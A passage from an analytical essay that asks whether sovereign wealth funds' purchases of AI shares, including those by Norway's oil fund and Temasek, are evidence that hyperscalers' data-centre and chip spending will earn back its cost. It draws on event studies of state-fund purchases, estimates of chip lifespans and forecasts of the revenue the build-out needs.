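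Share prices can also take longer to recover than the equipment lasts. Shares that have fallen by 53% must rise by 113% to regain their original price, which takes about 11 years at 7% a year. By then, a server bought in 2026 would be about five years past the end of its six-year life. The shareholder might recover the money through the company's other businesses or newer servers, but the old server could no longer earn back its cost.

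History gives some support for expecting a long wait. In the American market, the largest companies' share of market value peaked in the late 1960s and again around 2000, and about a decade of weak returns followed each time. Norges Bank is cautious about this evidence because there are few episodes and returns after high and low concentration differ only modestly.

Sometimes a patient owner must also put in more money. Temasek invested about S$1.1 billion in Sembcorp Marine, a shipyard group, from 2020, after a long slump in its industry. The company later merged with a rival to form Seatrium, which has made a net profit since 2024. By March 2026 Seatrium and two related companies were together worth over S$40 billion, up from S$14 billion before the restructuring, although rising markets and the other two companies' energy and property businesses may explain much of the increase. An AI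 developer that runs short of cash halfway through a project might need the same kind of help.

### When the government needs the money

A fund can wait for returns only as long as its government can. Nicolai Tangen, NBIM's chief executive, said in August that Norway's fund now pays for a quarter of the national budget (*The Finance Speech*, 2026). The share was about 10% a decade earlier, according to Fouche, in *Norway wealth fund CEO says fund's entire value could be lost*.

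Norway's fiscal rule limits withdrawals to about 3% of the fund a year. This year's budget takes out 579 billion kroner. If the fund fell by 35% from its August value of about 22,000 billion kroner, the limit would drop to about 430 billion, a quarter less than this year's withdrawal. If shares lost 80%, as in Tangen's more extreme example, it would drop to about 290 billion.

The government may go over the limit for a while in a crisis. But in a long slump its tax revenue would fall and its spending on benefits would rise, so it would want more money from the fund just when less was available. Norway also has oil and gas revenue, which DW puts at the equivalent of €63 billion for 2026. That is more than this year's withdrawal, so the fund could cover the withdrawal without selling shares as long as energy prices held up.

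Temasek can sell less of its portfolio quickly than its size suggests. Half of the portfolio is unlisted, and about a quarter is stakes of 20% or more in listed companies, which Temasek could not sell in a hurry without pushing down the price. The remaining quarter is mostly cash and smaller listed holdings. Temasek also receives dividends and payouts from the funds it invests in, which reduces its need to sell.

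### Whether eager shareholders make more spending right

A higher share price could make a project worth building by lowering the company's cost of capital. If state funds and other investors are keen to buy the company's shares, it can sell new ones at a higher price, and a project that was not worth building at a 9% cost of capital might be worth building at a lower one.

Economists often study this connection with Tobin's *q*, the market value of a company divided by what it would cost to replace everything the company owns. *Share Prices and Investment* (1996), a paper from Australia's central bank, explains that when *q* is above 1, investors value a dollar's worth of equipment at more than a dollar, so the company can make itself more valuable by buying more equipment.

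This works only if the next machine is like the ones the company already has. Suppose replacing the assets of our $1,000 billion company would cost $500 billion. Its *q* is 2, which seems to favour building. But the project that costs $100 billion and is worth $80 billion has a *q* of only 0.8, known as marginal *q*. Most of the company's market value may come from a search engine or a popular app, so it is a poor guide to the value of the next data centre. *Estimating Marginal Q* (2016) points out that marginal *q* can't be observed directly, so researchers usually use the company-wide average despite its faults.

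The average value of a company's existing assets can even move in the opposite direction to the return on new investment. *Share Prices and Investment* gives the example of a jump in energy prices, which makes existing factories less valuable but makes energy-saving equipment a better investment.

Cheaper equity does little for a bad project when the equipment wears out quickly. Suppose heavy buying raises the share price by 10% while expected dividends stay the same. The dividend yield falls from 2% to 1.8%. New shareholders are accepting a lower return, so the company's cost of capital falls from 9% to about 8.8%. This adds less than $0.5 billion to the value of the $80 billion project, which needs another $20 billion to break even. Closing that gap would take a cost of capital of about 1.9%. The effect is larger for buildings because they last longer. Cutting the rate from 9% to 8% adds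 3% to the value of six years of steady income and 11% to the value of 40 years of it.

Even this small effect requires shareholders who knowingly accept a lower return. Some funds might, because they can wait out a slump that would ruin other investors. But Temasek, by its own test, requires a higher return for more risk, so it is hardly offering cheap money. If buyers pay more for shares because they expect bigger profits, they still require the same return, and the company has no reason to accept worse projects.

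*When Does the Market Matter?* (Baker, Stein and Wurgler, 2003) models when a wrong share price should change what a company builds. Managers choose how much to invest and how many shares to sell, and lenders will finance only part of any new equipment. The answer depends on whether the shares are overpriced or underpriced, and on how much money the company already has.

If the shares are too expensive, the company should sell as many as it can but build no more than before. If it sells shares worth $40 billion for $50 billion, the existing owners gain $10 billion at the expense of the new ones, and they keep that gain if the company puts the money into government bonds. Spending it on projects worth less than they cost would reduce the gain.

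If a company's shares are underpriced but it has enough cash or unused borrowing capacity, it can ignore the share price and build every worthwhile project. Suppose a company without either must give up shares worth $1.20 for each dollar it raises, and lenders will cover half the cost of new equipment. Each dollar of equipment then needs 50 cents from new shares, which costs the existing owners an extra 10 cents. The company will build only projects worth at least $1.10 per dollar spent, so it will turn down one worth $1.05 that it ought to build. If a state fund's buying raises the share price to its proper level, the company can go ahead with that project, and in this case the fund's demand for shares justifies more spending.

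Baker and colleagues call companies that must sell shares to pay for their next worthwhile investment "equity-dependent". Such companies tend to be young and indebted, with little cash, unsteady income and plenty of opportunities to invest. When the researchers ranked companies on an index based on most of these traits, investment by the top fifth was almost three times as sensitive to *q* as investment by the bottom fifth. A high *q* can reflect good prospects rather than overpricing, so they also looked at share returns over the next three years. Higher investment was more strongly linked to poor later returns among equity-dependent companies, as one would expect if they had invested more when their shares were overpriced. But later returns are a noisy measure of mispricing, and earlier studies disagreed about whether share prices affect investment much.

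By this definition, the four hyperscalers are not equity-dependent. Even Alphabet, whose free cash flow was negative in the third quarter of 2026, can draw on its cash and borrow more. AI labs fit the definition much better, since they have relied on selling new shares to pay for their growth. So do developers such as Crusoe, and neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which rent out AI chips and are newer and more indebted than the hyperscalers.

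It is harder to argue that these companies' shares are too cheap. Norges Bank finds that investors have already priced in faster growth for American companies, and Tangen says the prices of many AI companies are based on expectations of enormous future profits. A developer with few backers is a more plausible example of an underpriced company than Anthropic, which raised $30 billion in one funding round.

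Baker and colleagues mention one exception to their result for overpriced shares. A company may have to spend the proceeds on something concrete, rather than leave them in government bonds, to justify selling the shares. AI labs may be in this position, since investors give them money largely to buy computing power. Eager shareholders would then cause more data centres to be built, but these would still be worth only the cash they bring in.

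## What a state investor's purchase is evidence of

A fund's decision to buy shares might be evidence about whether a data centre was worth building, even though its profit on those shares is not. Temasek employs analysts, meets executives and, when it invests in a private company, can ask for accounts that the public never sees. If a fund like that has looked closely at AI companies and bought shares, an outsider has some reason to be more confident in the spending. How much more confident depends on how likely the fund would have been to buy even if the spending were going to fail.

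### From 50% to 57%

Suppose an outsider thinks the build-out has a 50% chance of earning more than its cost of capital. Suppose also that a state fund has an 80% chance of buying AI shares if the spending will pay off and a 60% chance if it won't. Out of 200 equally likely futures, the spending pays off in 100, and the fund buys in 80 of those. It also buys in 60 of the 100 futures where the spending fails. The spending therefore pays off in 80 of the 140 futures with a purchase, so the purchase raises the outsider's estimate from 50% to 57%.

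Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

chance of paying off, given a purchase = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.57

The purchase moves the estimate by only seven points because the fund would probably have bought either way. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, here 0.8 to 0.6. These numbers are invented, but changing them shows how much the estimate depends on the kind of buyer.

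| Buyer | Buys if the spending will pay off | Buys if it won't | Chance of paying off after a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good at spotting failures | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% |
| The fund in the example | 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% |
| A fund with strong reasons to buy besides profit | 0.95 | 0.9 | 51% |
| An index fund | 1 | 1 | 50% |

A refusal by the fund in the example would be more informative than a purchase. The fund declines in 20 of the futures where the spending pays off and 40 of those where it doesn't, so a refusal would lower the estimated chance of the spending paying off from 50% to 33%. But funds rarely announce the deals they turn down, so outsiders mostly see purchases, which are weaker evidence.

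The 0.6 is high partly because a diversified fund can sensibly buy a stake in a company that will probably fail, like the start-up with a 30% chance of returning five times its cost. Someone who already puts the chance of success at 50% learns very little from such a purchase.

### What a fund can find out

The best reason to take a purchase seriously is that the fund may know things other people don't. Before buying into a private AI lab, it can check the company's accounts and contracts and question its managers. It might learn how much customers pay, how many renew, and what it costs to serve them. A fund that buys Microsoft shares on the stock exchange doesn't have this advantage, because the law restricts trading on important information that the company hasn't published.

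State funds seldom get a board seat, which would give them ongoing access to internal information. Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson (2015), in *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount*, examined 1,018 purchases of shares in listed companies by 19 state funds. The funds appointed directors in about 9% of these deals, compared with 25% for similar purchases by private investors. For purchases abroad, the figures were 7% and 29%. Temasek took board seats in about 6% of its 196 deals, although it bought an average of 19% of each company.

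Temasek has another source of information because it owns large stakes in companies that use AI. According to 龙, citing The Information, Temasek's managing director Martin Fichtner said that Singapore companies such as the bank DBS had begun to adopt AI widely and cut labour, which made the technology's value easier for investors to see. Temasek reasons that such savings bring revenue to AI companies, which supports spending on data centres and further research. Fichtner said that this cycle depends on there being a return on investment.

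Evidence of this kind bears directly on the demand for computing power, and an investor without a bank in its portfolio would have more trouble getting it. But it covers few customers. DBS could save a lot of money with AI even if the hyperscalers build more capacity than all their customers will pay for.

### How other investors react

If a state fund's purchase reveals good news about a company, other investors should bid up the shares when they hear of it. Researchers measure this with event studies, in which they estimate how a share normally moves with the market and subtract that from its actual movement in the days around the announcement. The difference is called the "abnormal return".

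In *Firm values and sovereign wealth fund investments*, Dewenter, Han and Malatesta (2010) studied 227 purchases and 45 sales by state funds. Shares rose by an average of 1.52% more than expected over the three days around a purchase, and they fell when a fund sold. In *Friends or foes?*, Kotter and Lel (2011) studied 417 purchases and found a rise of 2.25%.

Share prices may have risen because investors expected the fund to be a useful owner, not because they thought it knew something they didn't. Dewenter and colleagues found signs that the fund had monitored or influenced the company in slightly more than half of cases, which is consistent with this explanation. Kotter and Lel found no substantial long-run change in the companies' performance or governance, which fits it less well.

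A rise in share price after a state fund's purchase is also weak evidence unless we know how prices move when other investors buy. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore compared the state funds' purchases in their sample with 5,975 purchases by private financial firms from the same countries between 1980 and 2012. Share prices rose by 0.84% over three days when state funds bought and by 4.82% when private firms did.

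Much of that gap arises because state funds buy larger, more profitable companies, which have less room for a jump in value. To allow for this, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how likely each purchase was to come from a state fund, given features such as the company's size and country. They then paired each state purchase with the private purchase that had the closest estimate. In a second round of matching, which they could do for 558 state purchases, they added features of the deal, such as the size of the stake.

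| Purchases | Average abnormal return over three days |
|---|---|
| State funds | 0.50% |
| Private investors, chosen at random | 4.03% |
| Private investors, similar companies | 1.10% |
| Private investors, similar companies and similar deals | 1.81% |

The difference between the first and last rows, 1.31 percentage points, is the "sovereign wealth fund discount" of the title. Three years after the purchase, the state funds' companies earned 1.76 percentage points less on their assets than before it, while the matched companies showed no clear change. The gap in sales growth was larger, at about 12 points.

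Other investors may have thought the state funds were worse at choosing companies, or feared that a government would interfere. The researchers think fear of interference is the more likely explanation, because the discount was larger when politically controlled funds took big stakes. They classed 11 of the 19 funds as political, using a 2008 scorecard of whether managers made the investment decisions themselves. Temasek and GIC were among the other eight, so the discount is weak evidence against either of them.

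These results may not apply to AI. Only 64 of the 1,018 purchases were in technology companies, and nearly half took place during a banking crisis. About 13% put new money into the company. All of the companies were listed, so the study can't show what a fund learns from inspecting a private AI lab.

Results over longer periods depend heavily on what the purchases are compared with. Bortolotti, Fotak and colleagues (2009), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Investment Patterns and Performance*, followed 802 purchases by 33 funds and found average abnormal returns as low as −6.25% over two years. But an earlier draft of *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* found no evidence that shares bought by state funds did worse in the long run than shares bought by private investors. Knill, Lee and Mauck (2012), whose study Bortolotti and colleagues discuss, covered 231 purchases and found that the shares had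 lower returns over five years, even after adjusting for their smaller price swings.

Newer work has mostly looked at the causes of the discount. *Taming Leviathan*, by Bortolotti, Fotak and Loss, found that the discount was larger for purchases at home and for funds from non-democratic countries, and that funds could reduce it by signalling that they would stay passive. A smaller study by Martínez Fernández, on companies in Saudi Arabia and Spain, found that state funds' investments were linked to share prices but not to profitability.

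None of these studies supports the 80% in the first row of the earlier table. A typical state purchase moves a share price by a percent or two, less than a comparable private purchase, and the company's profits don't usually improve.

### Funds that would buy anyway

Norway's oil fund follows an index, so it would own Microsoft and Alphabet whether or not their data centres were going to pay off. Its holdings are therefore not an endorsement of the spending. Karin Thorburn of the Norwegian School of Economics told DW that the fund's managers have "almost no room" to deviate from the index.

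In 2026 Norges Bank advised the finance ministry against capping the fund's holdings in single companies or sectors, and said that the ministry must accept concentration risk as a feature of a market-weighted index. The bank argued that a cap could make the fund miss the gains of the best companies, and its own analysis showed that lower caps on single companies had consistently produced lower returns since 1994. A cap on technology also wouldn't limit holdings in companies in other sectors whose share prices depend on AI. The bank was arguing for accepting the market's valuation of AI, without adding a favourable judgement of its own.

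Judging by share prices, investors seem to treat Norway's purchases in the same way. When Bortolotti and colleagues left Norway out, the average abnormal return for state funds rose from 0.84% to 2.38%. Norway made nearly half of the purchases in the full sample, so these figures imply an average of about −0.7% for Norway alone, which gives little sign that investors saw its purchases as good news. The dating method may explain part of the result, though, because the researchers dated Norway's purchases by its regulatory filings, which come out some time after the fund buys.

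Other funds buy for reasons besides profit. *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar, 2013) describes three purposes that governments give them: saving for future generations, smoothing uneven state revenue, and holding strategic investments. Euronext reports that Javier Capapé of IE University sees growing interest in strategic investments. It lists backing for OpenAI from Abu Dhabi's MGX and for the AI lab xAI from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Oman.

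One strategic aim of Gulf states is access to chips. The United States controls exports of the most advanced AI chips, so a Gulf government that wants its own large data centres needs US permission. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the White House, the Emirates also committed to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. A government may sensibly buy a $1 billion stake in an American AI project that is likely to lose $100 million if the purchase helps to secure chips worth more than that loss to the national economy. It is hard to know how much this aim mattered in any particular deal, but it makes a purchase more likely even when the spending on data centres and chips won't pay off.

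Gulf states also want income that doesn't depend on oil, which can be a purely financial aim. When the oil price falls, Kuwait's government loses revenue, so an investment that holds its value at such times is worth more to Kuwait than to an American saver. Kuwait's fund might reasonably accept an expected return of 7% where the saver would want 9%, but the hyperscaler still has to earn its own cost of capital.

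These motives matter less for Temasek, since Singapore's government stays out of its investment decisions. Temasek is probably the closest of the funds discussed here to the one in the 57% example.

### Ten buyers who may count as one

Several state funds have bought into the same AI companies, which could be strong evidence if each fund judged independently. With the example's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 for each fund, ten independent purchases would raise the chance of success from 50% to about 95%. If nine of the funds copied the first, the chance would rise only to 57%, as it would after a single purchase.

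Sovereign wealth funds tend to buy what has already gone up. In a working paper also called *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds*, Lerner, Bernstein and Schoar (2009) studied funds' direct private-equity investments (2,662 of them, according to NBER's summary (2009)). They found that funds were more likely to invest at home when share prices at home were high, and abroad when foreign prices were high, which they call a form of trend chasing.

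In the year after funds bought shares in a company at home, price/earnings ratios (share prices divided by yearly profits) in that company's industry fell, whereas they rose after purchases abroad. American AI companies are foreign to Temasek and the Gulf funds, so this part of the record is in their favour. But a year is a short test. A fund that bought a broad range of American internet shares at the end of 1998 would have been in profit a year later but would have lost money by the end of 2002.

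Bernstein and colleagues (2013) found that funds with more involvement by politicians tended to buy where price/earnings ratios were inflated, and that these ratios later fell. Funds that relied on outside managers showed the opposite pattern. The data couldn't show whether the politicians caused the bad timing.

Bortolotti and colleagues also found that state funds favoured companies whose shares had risen unusually fast over the previous year, whereas Kotter and Lel found that they preferred poor performers in financial difficulty. Neither study covers the AI boom, but The Information, as relayed by 龙, reported that the arrival of patient capital like Temasek's turned the mood in AI investment from caution to fear of missing out.

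Changes in a fund's holdings don't reveal much about herding either. GIC's share of assets in the Americas rose from 44% to 53% in the two years to March 2026. IFSWF says this could reflect a deliberate shift, rising American share prices or the appeal of AI investments. If American prices rose faster than others, the American portion of a fund's assets would have grown even if the fund bought nothing.

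Even funds that never look at each other's portfolios read the same company forecasts and talk to the same executives. If those forecasts are too optimistic, the funds will all make the same mistake. Ten purchases are therefore stronger evidence than one, but probably much weaker evidence than ten independent judgements.

### Banks, FTX and some successes

In late 2007 and early 2008, state funds publicly bought tens of billions of dollars' worth of stakes in Western banks that needed money to cover losses on mortgage investments. Many people took the purchases as a sign that patient investors had confidence in the banks.

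| Fund | Bank and date | Amount | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority | Citigroup, November 2007 | $7.5 billion | Had to accept shares at $31.83 each from 2010, when they traded at about $4 |
| Kuwait Investment Authority | Citigroup, January 2008 | $3 billion | Sold for $4.1 billion in December 2009 |
| GIC | Citigroup, January 2008 | $6.9 billion | Made $1.6 billion on the part it sold in September 2009 |
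| GIC | UBS, December 2007 | 11 billion Swiss francs | Received shares in 2010 at about three times their market price, and sold some at a loss in 2017 |
| Temasek | Merrill Lynch, December 2007 | $4.4 billion at first | Sold out in early 2009, losing billions of dollars |

Abu Dhabi and Kuwait bought into Citigroup within two months of each other, but their investments turned out differently, mostly because of the terms of their contracts. In 2009 Citigroup let Kuwait and Singapore's GIC swap their special shares for ordinary ones at $3.25 each. Abu Dhabi's contract fixed a price almost ten times as high, although the fund collected 11% a year until the conversion. Kuwait's profit was not evidence that Citigroup had lent wisely, because the American government had rescued the bank by then.

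The funds' patience didn't always help. After a takeover turned Temasek's stake into Bank of America shares, Temasek sold them near the bottom of the market, and they recovered much of their value later in 2009.

Temasek's investment in the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was much smaller but more embarrassing. Temasek invested $275 million between October 2021 and January 2022, after about eight months of due diligence, including a review of audited accounts. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and Temasek wrote its stake down to zero. A jury later convicted the founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. Temasek cut the pay of its senior management and of the team that had recommended the investment.

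The case shows that due diligence by a well-staffed fund can miss something fundamental. Private investors such as Sequoia Capital missed it too, so the failure isn't specific to state investors. Temasek's failure to detect a fraud is also little evidence of how well it can judge demand for computing power. The loss was 0.09% of its portfolio, about what one would expect a diversified fund to put into a risky bet.

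Temasek has also chosen well. In 2014 it joined a funding round that valued the Dutch payments company Adyen at $1.5 billion. Adyen went public in 2018 at about €7 billion, and Temasek still holds a stake.

The collapse of FTX also led to one of the best state investments in AI. FTX had bought a stake in Anthropic, and in March 2024 its bankruptcy administrators sold most of it to raise money for creditors. The largest buyer, a company owned by Mubadala, paid about $500 million at a valuation of under $20 billion. Eighteen months later, a funding round valued Anthropic at $183 billion. The gain, however, came from what later investors were willing to pay.

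Returns on whole portfolios are a fairer guide to a fund's foresight than a few famous deals, since people remember the extremes. *After A Record Year, Temasek's Bigger AI Bet* (Mandal, 2026) reports that each of Temasek's three segments, including the direct investments that hold its AI stakes, returned between 7.6% and 8.1% a year over the past decade. Norway's fund earned more than 70% on its shares over three years, according to Norges Bank, mostly by following an index. Both results are respectable, but neither suggests that the fund can predict much better than other large investors.

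### What the funds' managers think

Another weakness of Jane Atherton's statement that Temasek isn't worried about AI spending is that Temasek would gain if other investors stayed confident. It holds stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on the computing power that hyperscalers are building. Unlike a purchase, the statement also put none of Temasek's money at risk.

Temasek plans to buy more AI shares, though, so she also had some interest in lower prices. Still, it makes sense to give more weight to managers whose statements could lower the value of what they own.

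Several Temasek executives have expressed reservations about AI investment. Chia Song Hwee, who runs its global investment arm, told reporters in July 2026 that overvaluation in AI was "unavoidable" and that nobody could predict when a correction would come, according to Mandal. A month earlier, Aftab Mathur, a managing director for venture and growth investments, had said it was too early to tell where AI would fail to work inside companies. Dilhan Pillay, the chief executive, thought the money could be more spread out.

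These views don't directly contradict Atherton's. The hyperscalers' spending could be sound even if AI shares are too expensive, and Temasek could buy overpriced shares because it expects profits to catch up by 2031. But Pillay's remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that the money is already going where it will do the most good. And if Temasek's own staff think the returns are still unproven, its purchases can't be proof of them.

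Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's fund, was gloomier in August 2026. *Chief Investment Officer* reported on his speech, "The Oil Fund Could Disappear, and It's More Likely Than We Like to Believe", in which he said that no country had ever kept a large financial fortune for long and that a decade of weak markets would be the ultimate test of the fund. According to DW, he called a massive loss in an extreme market collapse "not completely improbable" and warned that the boom in AI chip shares was a serious risk.

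Norway's own stress test shows how large the loss could be, but Tangen couldn't have sold most of the fund's technology shares even if he had wanted to.

Managers with more freedom are also keeping their AI shares. Bill Megginson, who co-wrote the study of the sovereign wealth fund discount, told DW that many established fund managers share Tangen's caution about share prices but are "staying the course, queasily." He thinks few want to take profits while such a large build-out shows little sign of weakness. Managers who think this way would own AI shares today whether or not the spending pays off.

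## What the equipment must earn to repay its cost

Sovereign wealth funds' purchases of AI equity are weak evidence about the build-out, so premise 2 needs a more direct test. The data centres and chips have to bring in enough cash to repay their cost, plus a return, before they wear out or become obsolete. The amount required depends mostly on how long the chips keep earning.

### The yearly payment on $100 billion

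Depreciation is the yearly charge that spreads an asset's cost over its useful life. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of Alphabet's spending went to servers and networking equipment, which have six-year lives, and 35% went to data centres. If a company divides $100 billion in the same way and its buildings last 20 years, depreciation is about $10.8 billion a year on the equipment and $1.75 billion on the buildings, or $12.6 billion in total.

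Suppose this equipment brings in $15 billion a year after the company has paid for power and staff. The company reports a profit of $2.4 billion before tax, but the investment is still a poor one, because depreciation leaves out the cost of capital. The level yearly payment that covers both is:

payment = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here C is the cost, r is the cost of capital and n is the number of years the asset lasts. If r is 8%, the $65 billion of servers must bring in $14.06 billion a year for six years, and the $35 billion of buildings must bring in $3.56 billion a year for 20 years. The total is about $17.6 billion a year, after paying for power and staff but before tax.

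| How long the servers last | Needed each year at 8% | Needed each year at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $28.8 billion | $30.2 billion |
| 4 years | $23.2 billion | $24.6 billion |
| 6 years | $17.6 billion | $19.0 billion |
| 8 years | $14.9 billion | $16.3 billion |

Raising the cost of capital by two percentage points adds $1.4 billion a year, while cutting the life of the servers from six years to four adds $5.6 billion, four times as much. The life of the buildings matters far less. At an 8% cost of capital, the total is $19.3 billion if the buildings last ten years and $17.0 billion if they last 40.

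Chip life also affects how much companies will have to spend. In the Goldman Sachs report *Tracking Trillions*, Lee and Greenbaum (2026) put it first among four assumptions that determine the size of the build-out, because small changes in how often companies replace chips change the total by hundreds of billions of dollars.

### How long AI chips keep earning

Hyperscalers used to assume that servers would last three or four years, and now they assume five or six. The investor Michael Burry called this one of the more common frauds of the modern era and estimated that it would understate the industry's depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) questions this, because companies that plan to replace equipment at different times can reasonably use different lives, and a company that picks too long a life eventually has to report the loss.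 In early 2025, for example, Amazon cut the assumed life of some equipment from six years to five because of the pace of AI development, and recorded about $920 million in charges on equipment it decided to retire early. In the same reporting season, Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years.

The payment formula should use the time a server actually earns money rather than its accounting life, because the choice of accounting life doesn't change the cash the server brings in. The evidence on how long servers earn money is mixed.

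Replacement records don't support the claim in Sayers (2026), *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*, that heat, constant use and little maintenance wear out data centre GPUs in one to three years. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, reports that a research cluster called Delta replaced only six of its 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, or 0.36% a year for the A100 and 0.82% for the H100. The often-quoted failure rate of 9% a year counts the times a faulty chip or its memory interrupted one of Meta's training runs, and a restart fixes most memory errors. Google Cloud also kept its last P100s in service until September 2026, nine years after launch, and Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight.

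The Delta figures for the H100 cover only 146 days, and none of these records covers the newest systems, which draw far more power per rack. The records are still much better evidence than a general claim about heat.

A chip that still works may earn very little. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, points out that working old chips don't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment pays. If a new machine does the same work for a third of the cost, the owner of the old one has to charge less to keep customers. Zeoli thinks the hardware lasts longer than either side assumes, but also says that a GPU earns most of its money early.

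Suppose the $65 billion of servers bring in $14.06 billion in their first year, as the formula requires, but their income then falls by 20% a year. Even if they run for the full six years, the cash is worth about $42 billion today, discounted at 8% a year, so the company loses $23 billion. To break even with the same rate of decline, the servers would have to bring in $21.8 billion in the first year.

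Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that better software slows this decline by keeping old hardware productive, and Nvidia makes a similar case to lenders, according to SiliconANGLE. The decline is also slower because owners can't always swap in new chips, which may need different buildings, power and cooling. Six years of use therefore looks realistic, but it is much less certain that income will stay level for that long, especially since the recent evidence comes from a shortage, when customers will rent almost anything.

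### What the cloud businesses bring in now

Cloud revenue is growing faster than at the start of the year. In the third quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled from a year earlier and Azure's rose by 48%, according to Chittum (2026), *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Revenue at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rose by 39%, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN)*. In the first quarter, Google Cloud's revenue grew by 63%, Azure's by 40% and AWS's by 28%. These totals include ordinary cloud services as well as AI, and some of the money comes from AI labs that are spending investors' cash.

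Growth would probably have been faster with more equipment. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that demand still exceeded supply. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July that AWS would lack the capacity to meet demand in 2026 and probably in 2027 (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*). Scarcity also raises costs. The high price of memory and other components added $20 billion to Amazon's planned spending for 2026. At 8%, the equipment must earn about $3.5 billion more a year to cover that increase, which gives Amazon no extra capacity to rent out.

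Fitzgerald tracks AWS's capital spending separately from that of Amazon's warehouses, which allows a rough test of the return. AWS spent $51.1 billion in the third quarter, up 18% from the previous quarter and 102% from a year earlier. If spending rose steadily in between, AWS spent about $137 billion in the year to June 2026, and that equipment probably accounts for much of its recent growth. If AWS's mix of servers and buildings matches Alphabet's, repaying the $137 billion at 8% takes about $24 billion a year.

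Bishop (2026) reports in *Andy Jassy’s prediction* that AWS's revenue is running at $184 billion a year, so growth of 39% means it added about $52 billion. If half of that is left after running costs, AWS gains $26 billion a year in cash, just enough to cover the annual payment on the equipment. If the servers last only four years, the payment rises to about $32 billion and the added cash no longer covers it.

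This test is crude because some of the $137 billion went to sites that haven't opened or to replacing worn-out machines, some of the growth came from older equipment, and the 50% margin is an assumption. Jassy said in October that AI operating margins were "rapidly improving" and ahead of where the older cloud business had been at a similar stage, but *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) gives no figure for them. He also said that a cloud provider's operating margin is about 35 percentage points lower on capacity it rents from neoclouds than in data centres it leases for the long term. The same customer can therefore be profitable for one provider and not for another.

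If Amazon's forecast of more than 40% growth in both 2027 and 2028 proves right, AWS would earn enough to repay its spending on equipment. Growth of 40% over the next year would add about $74 billion to AWS's revenue, or $37 billion in cash at the same margin. That cash would cover the payments on $210 billion of spending if servers last six years, or $160 billion if they last four. Both amounts exceed AWS's likely spending in 2026. AWS accounted for about 65% of Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter, and the same share of the $220 billion planned for 2026 would be $143 billion.

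Jassy also expects AWS's revenue to reach $1 trillion a year within five to ten years. That would take annual growth of 40% over five years or 18% over ten. Amazon has some basis for the nearer forecast, since Jassy says it can see large capacity deals into 2029.

Meta's return is harder to judge because much of it would come through advertising. Its management said in October that its AI system Muse is very expensive to run. Meta expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and says this will make it profitable once revenue is large enough.

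### Estimates of the revenue needed

Doubts about the return predate most of the spending. Goldman Sachs published "Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?" in June 2024, according to Centric DXB's *The $725 Billion Structural Trap*. AWS's revenue was then about $105 billion a year and has since risen by about three-quarters. Later estimates were also made when the build-out was smaller than it is now. JPMorgan calculated that the industry needed $650 billion a year in new revenue to earn a 10% return, according to the investor blog post *This Obviously is an AI Bubble. The Math Says So*. Futurism's *Cloud Burn* reports that the hedge fund manager Harris Kupperman thought revenue would have to rise tenfold just to break even, partly because he expected parts to wear out quickly.

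The consultancy Bain (2025) estimated that the world would need $2 trillion a year in revenue by 2030 to pay for AI computing. The National's *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031* (2026) reports that Bain raised the figure a year later to $6 trillion a year by 2031, with annual spending of up to $1.5 trillion. The uses Bain can identify today would bring in only $1.2–1.8 trillion, according to McGeever's *You Won't Believe How Much Revenue AI Titans Need To Haul In* (2026). The rest would have to come from new products, robots and other applications.

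For its first estimate, Bain used the ratio of capital spending to revenue that it considers sustainable for cloud companies, and calculated that $500 billion of spending would need $2 trillion of revenue to support it. The new estimate has the same ratio, with four dollars of revenue for each dollar of spending. This ratio doesn't account for how long chips last or what return investors need, so it is a better guide to what a healthy cloud business has looked like than to the point at which a data centre breaks even.

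An October model by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School, described in EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026), covers nearly $9 trillion of investment in the United States from 2025 to 2032. The finished capacity needs $3.55 trillion in annual revenue to earn a 10% return, assuming the equipment lasts six years and half of revenue is left as cash. That rises to $5.38 trillion if only a third of revenue is left as cash, and to $5.7 trillion if the equipment lasts three years. The payment formula gives almost the same result as the $3.55 trillion estimate, since 19% of $9 trillion is $1.7 trillion in cash, or $3.4 trillion in revenue at a 50% margin.

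The research firm Gartner is more pessimistic. It calculates that data-centre owners need to receive $8.5 trillion in total by the end of 2030 to cover their announced spending and earn a 12% return, but will receive at most $3.6 trillion (Hong, 2026, *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*). The 2030 deadline makes the gap look worse than it is, because Gartner expects annual spending to approach $2 trillion by then, and servers bought that year should keep earning until about 2036. Even a data centre on track to earn its required return will have repaid only a fraction of its cost after a year. Gartner thinks the earliest owners could reach the 12% return is the end of 2032.

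| Estimate | Revenue needed | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | $650 billion a year in new revenue | 10% return |
| Bain, 2025 | $2 trillion a year by 2030 | $500 billion of yearly spending, four dollars of revenue per dollar spent |
| Bain, 2026 | $6 trillion a year by 2031 | Up to $1.5 trillion of yearly spending |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, October 2026 | $3.55 trillion a year once capacity is mature | United States only, 10% return, 50% cash margin, six-year equipment |
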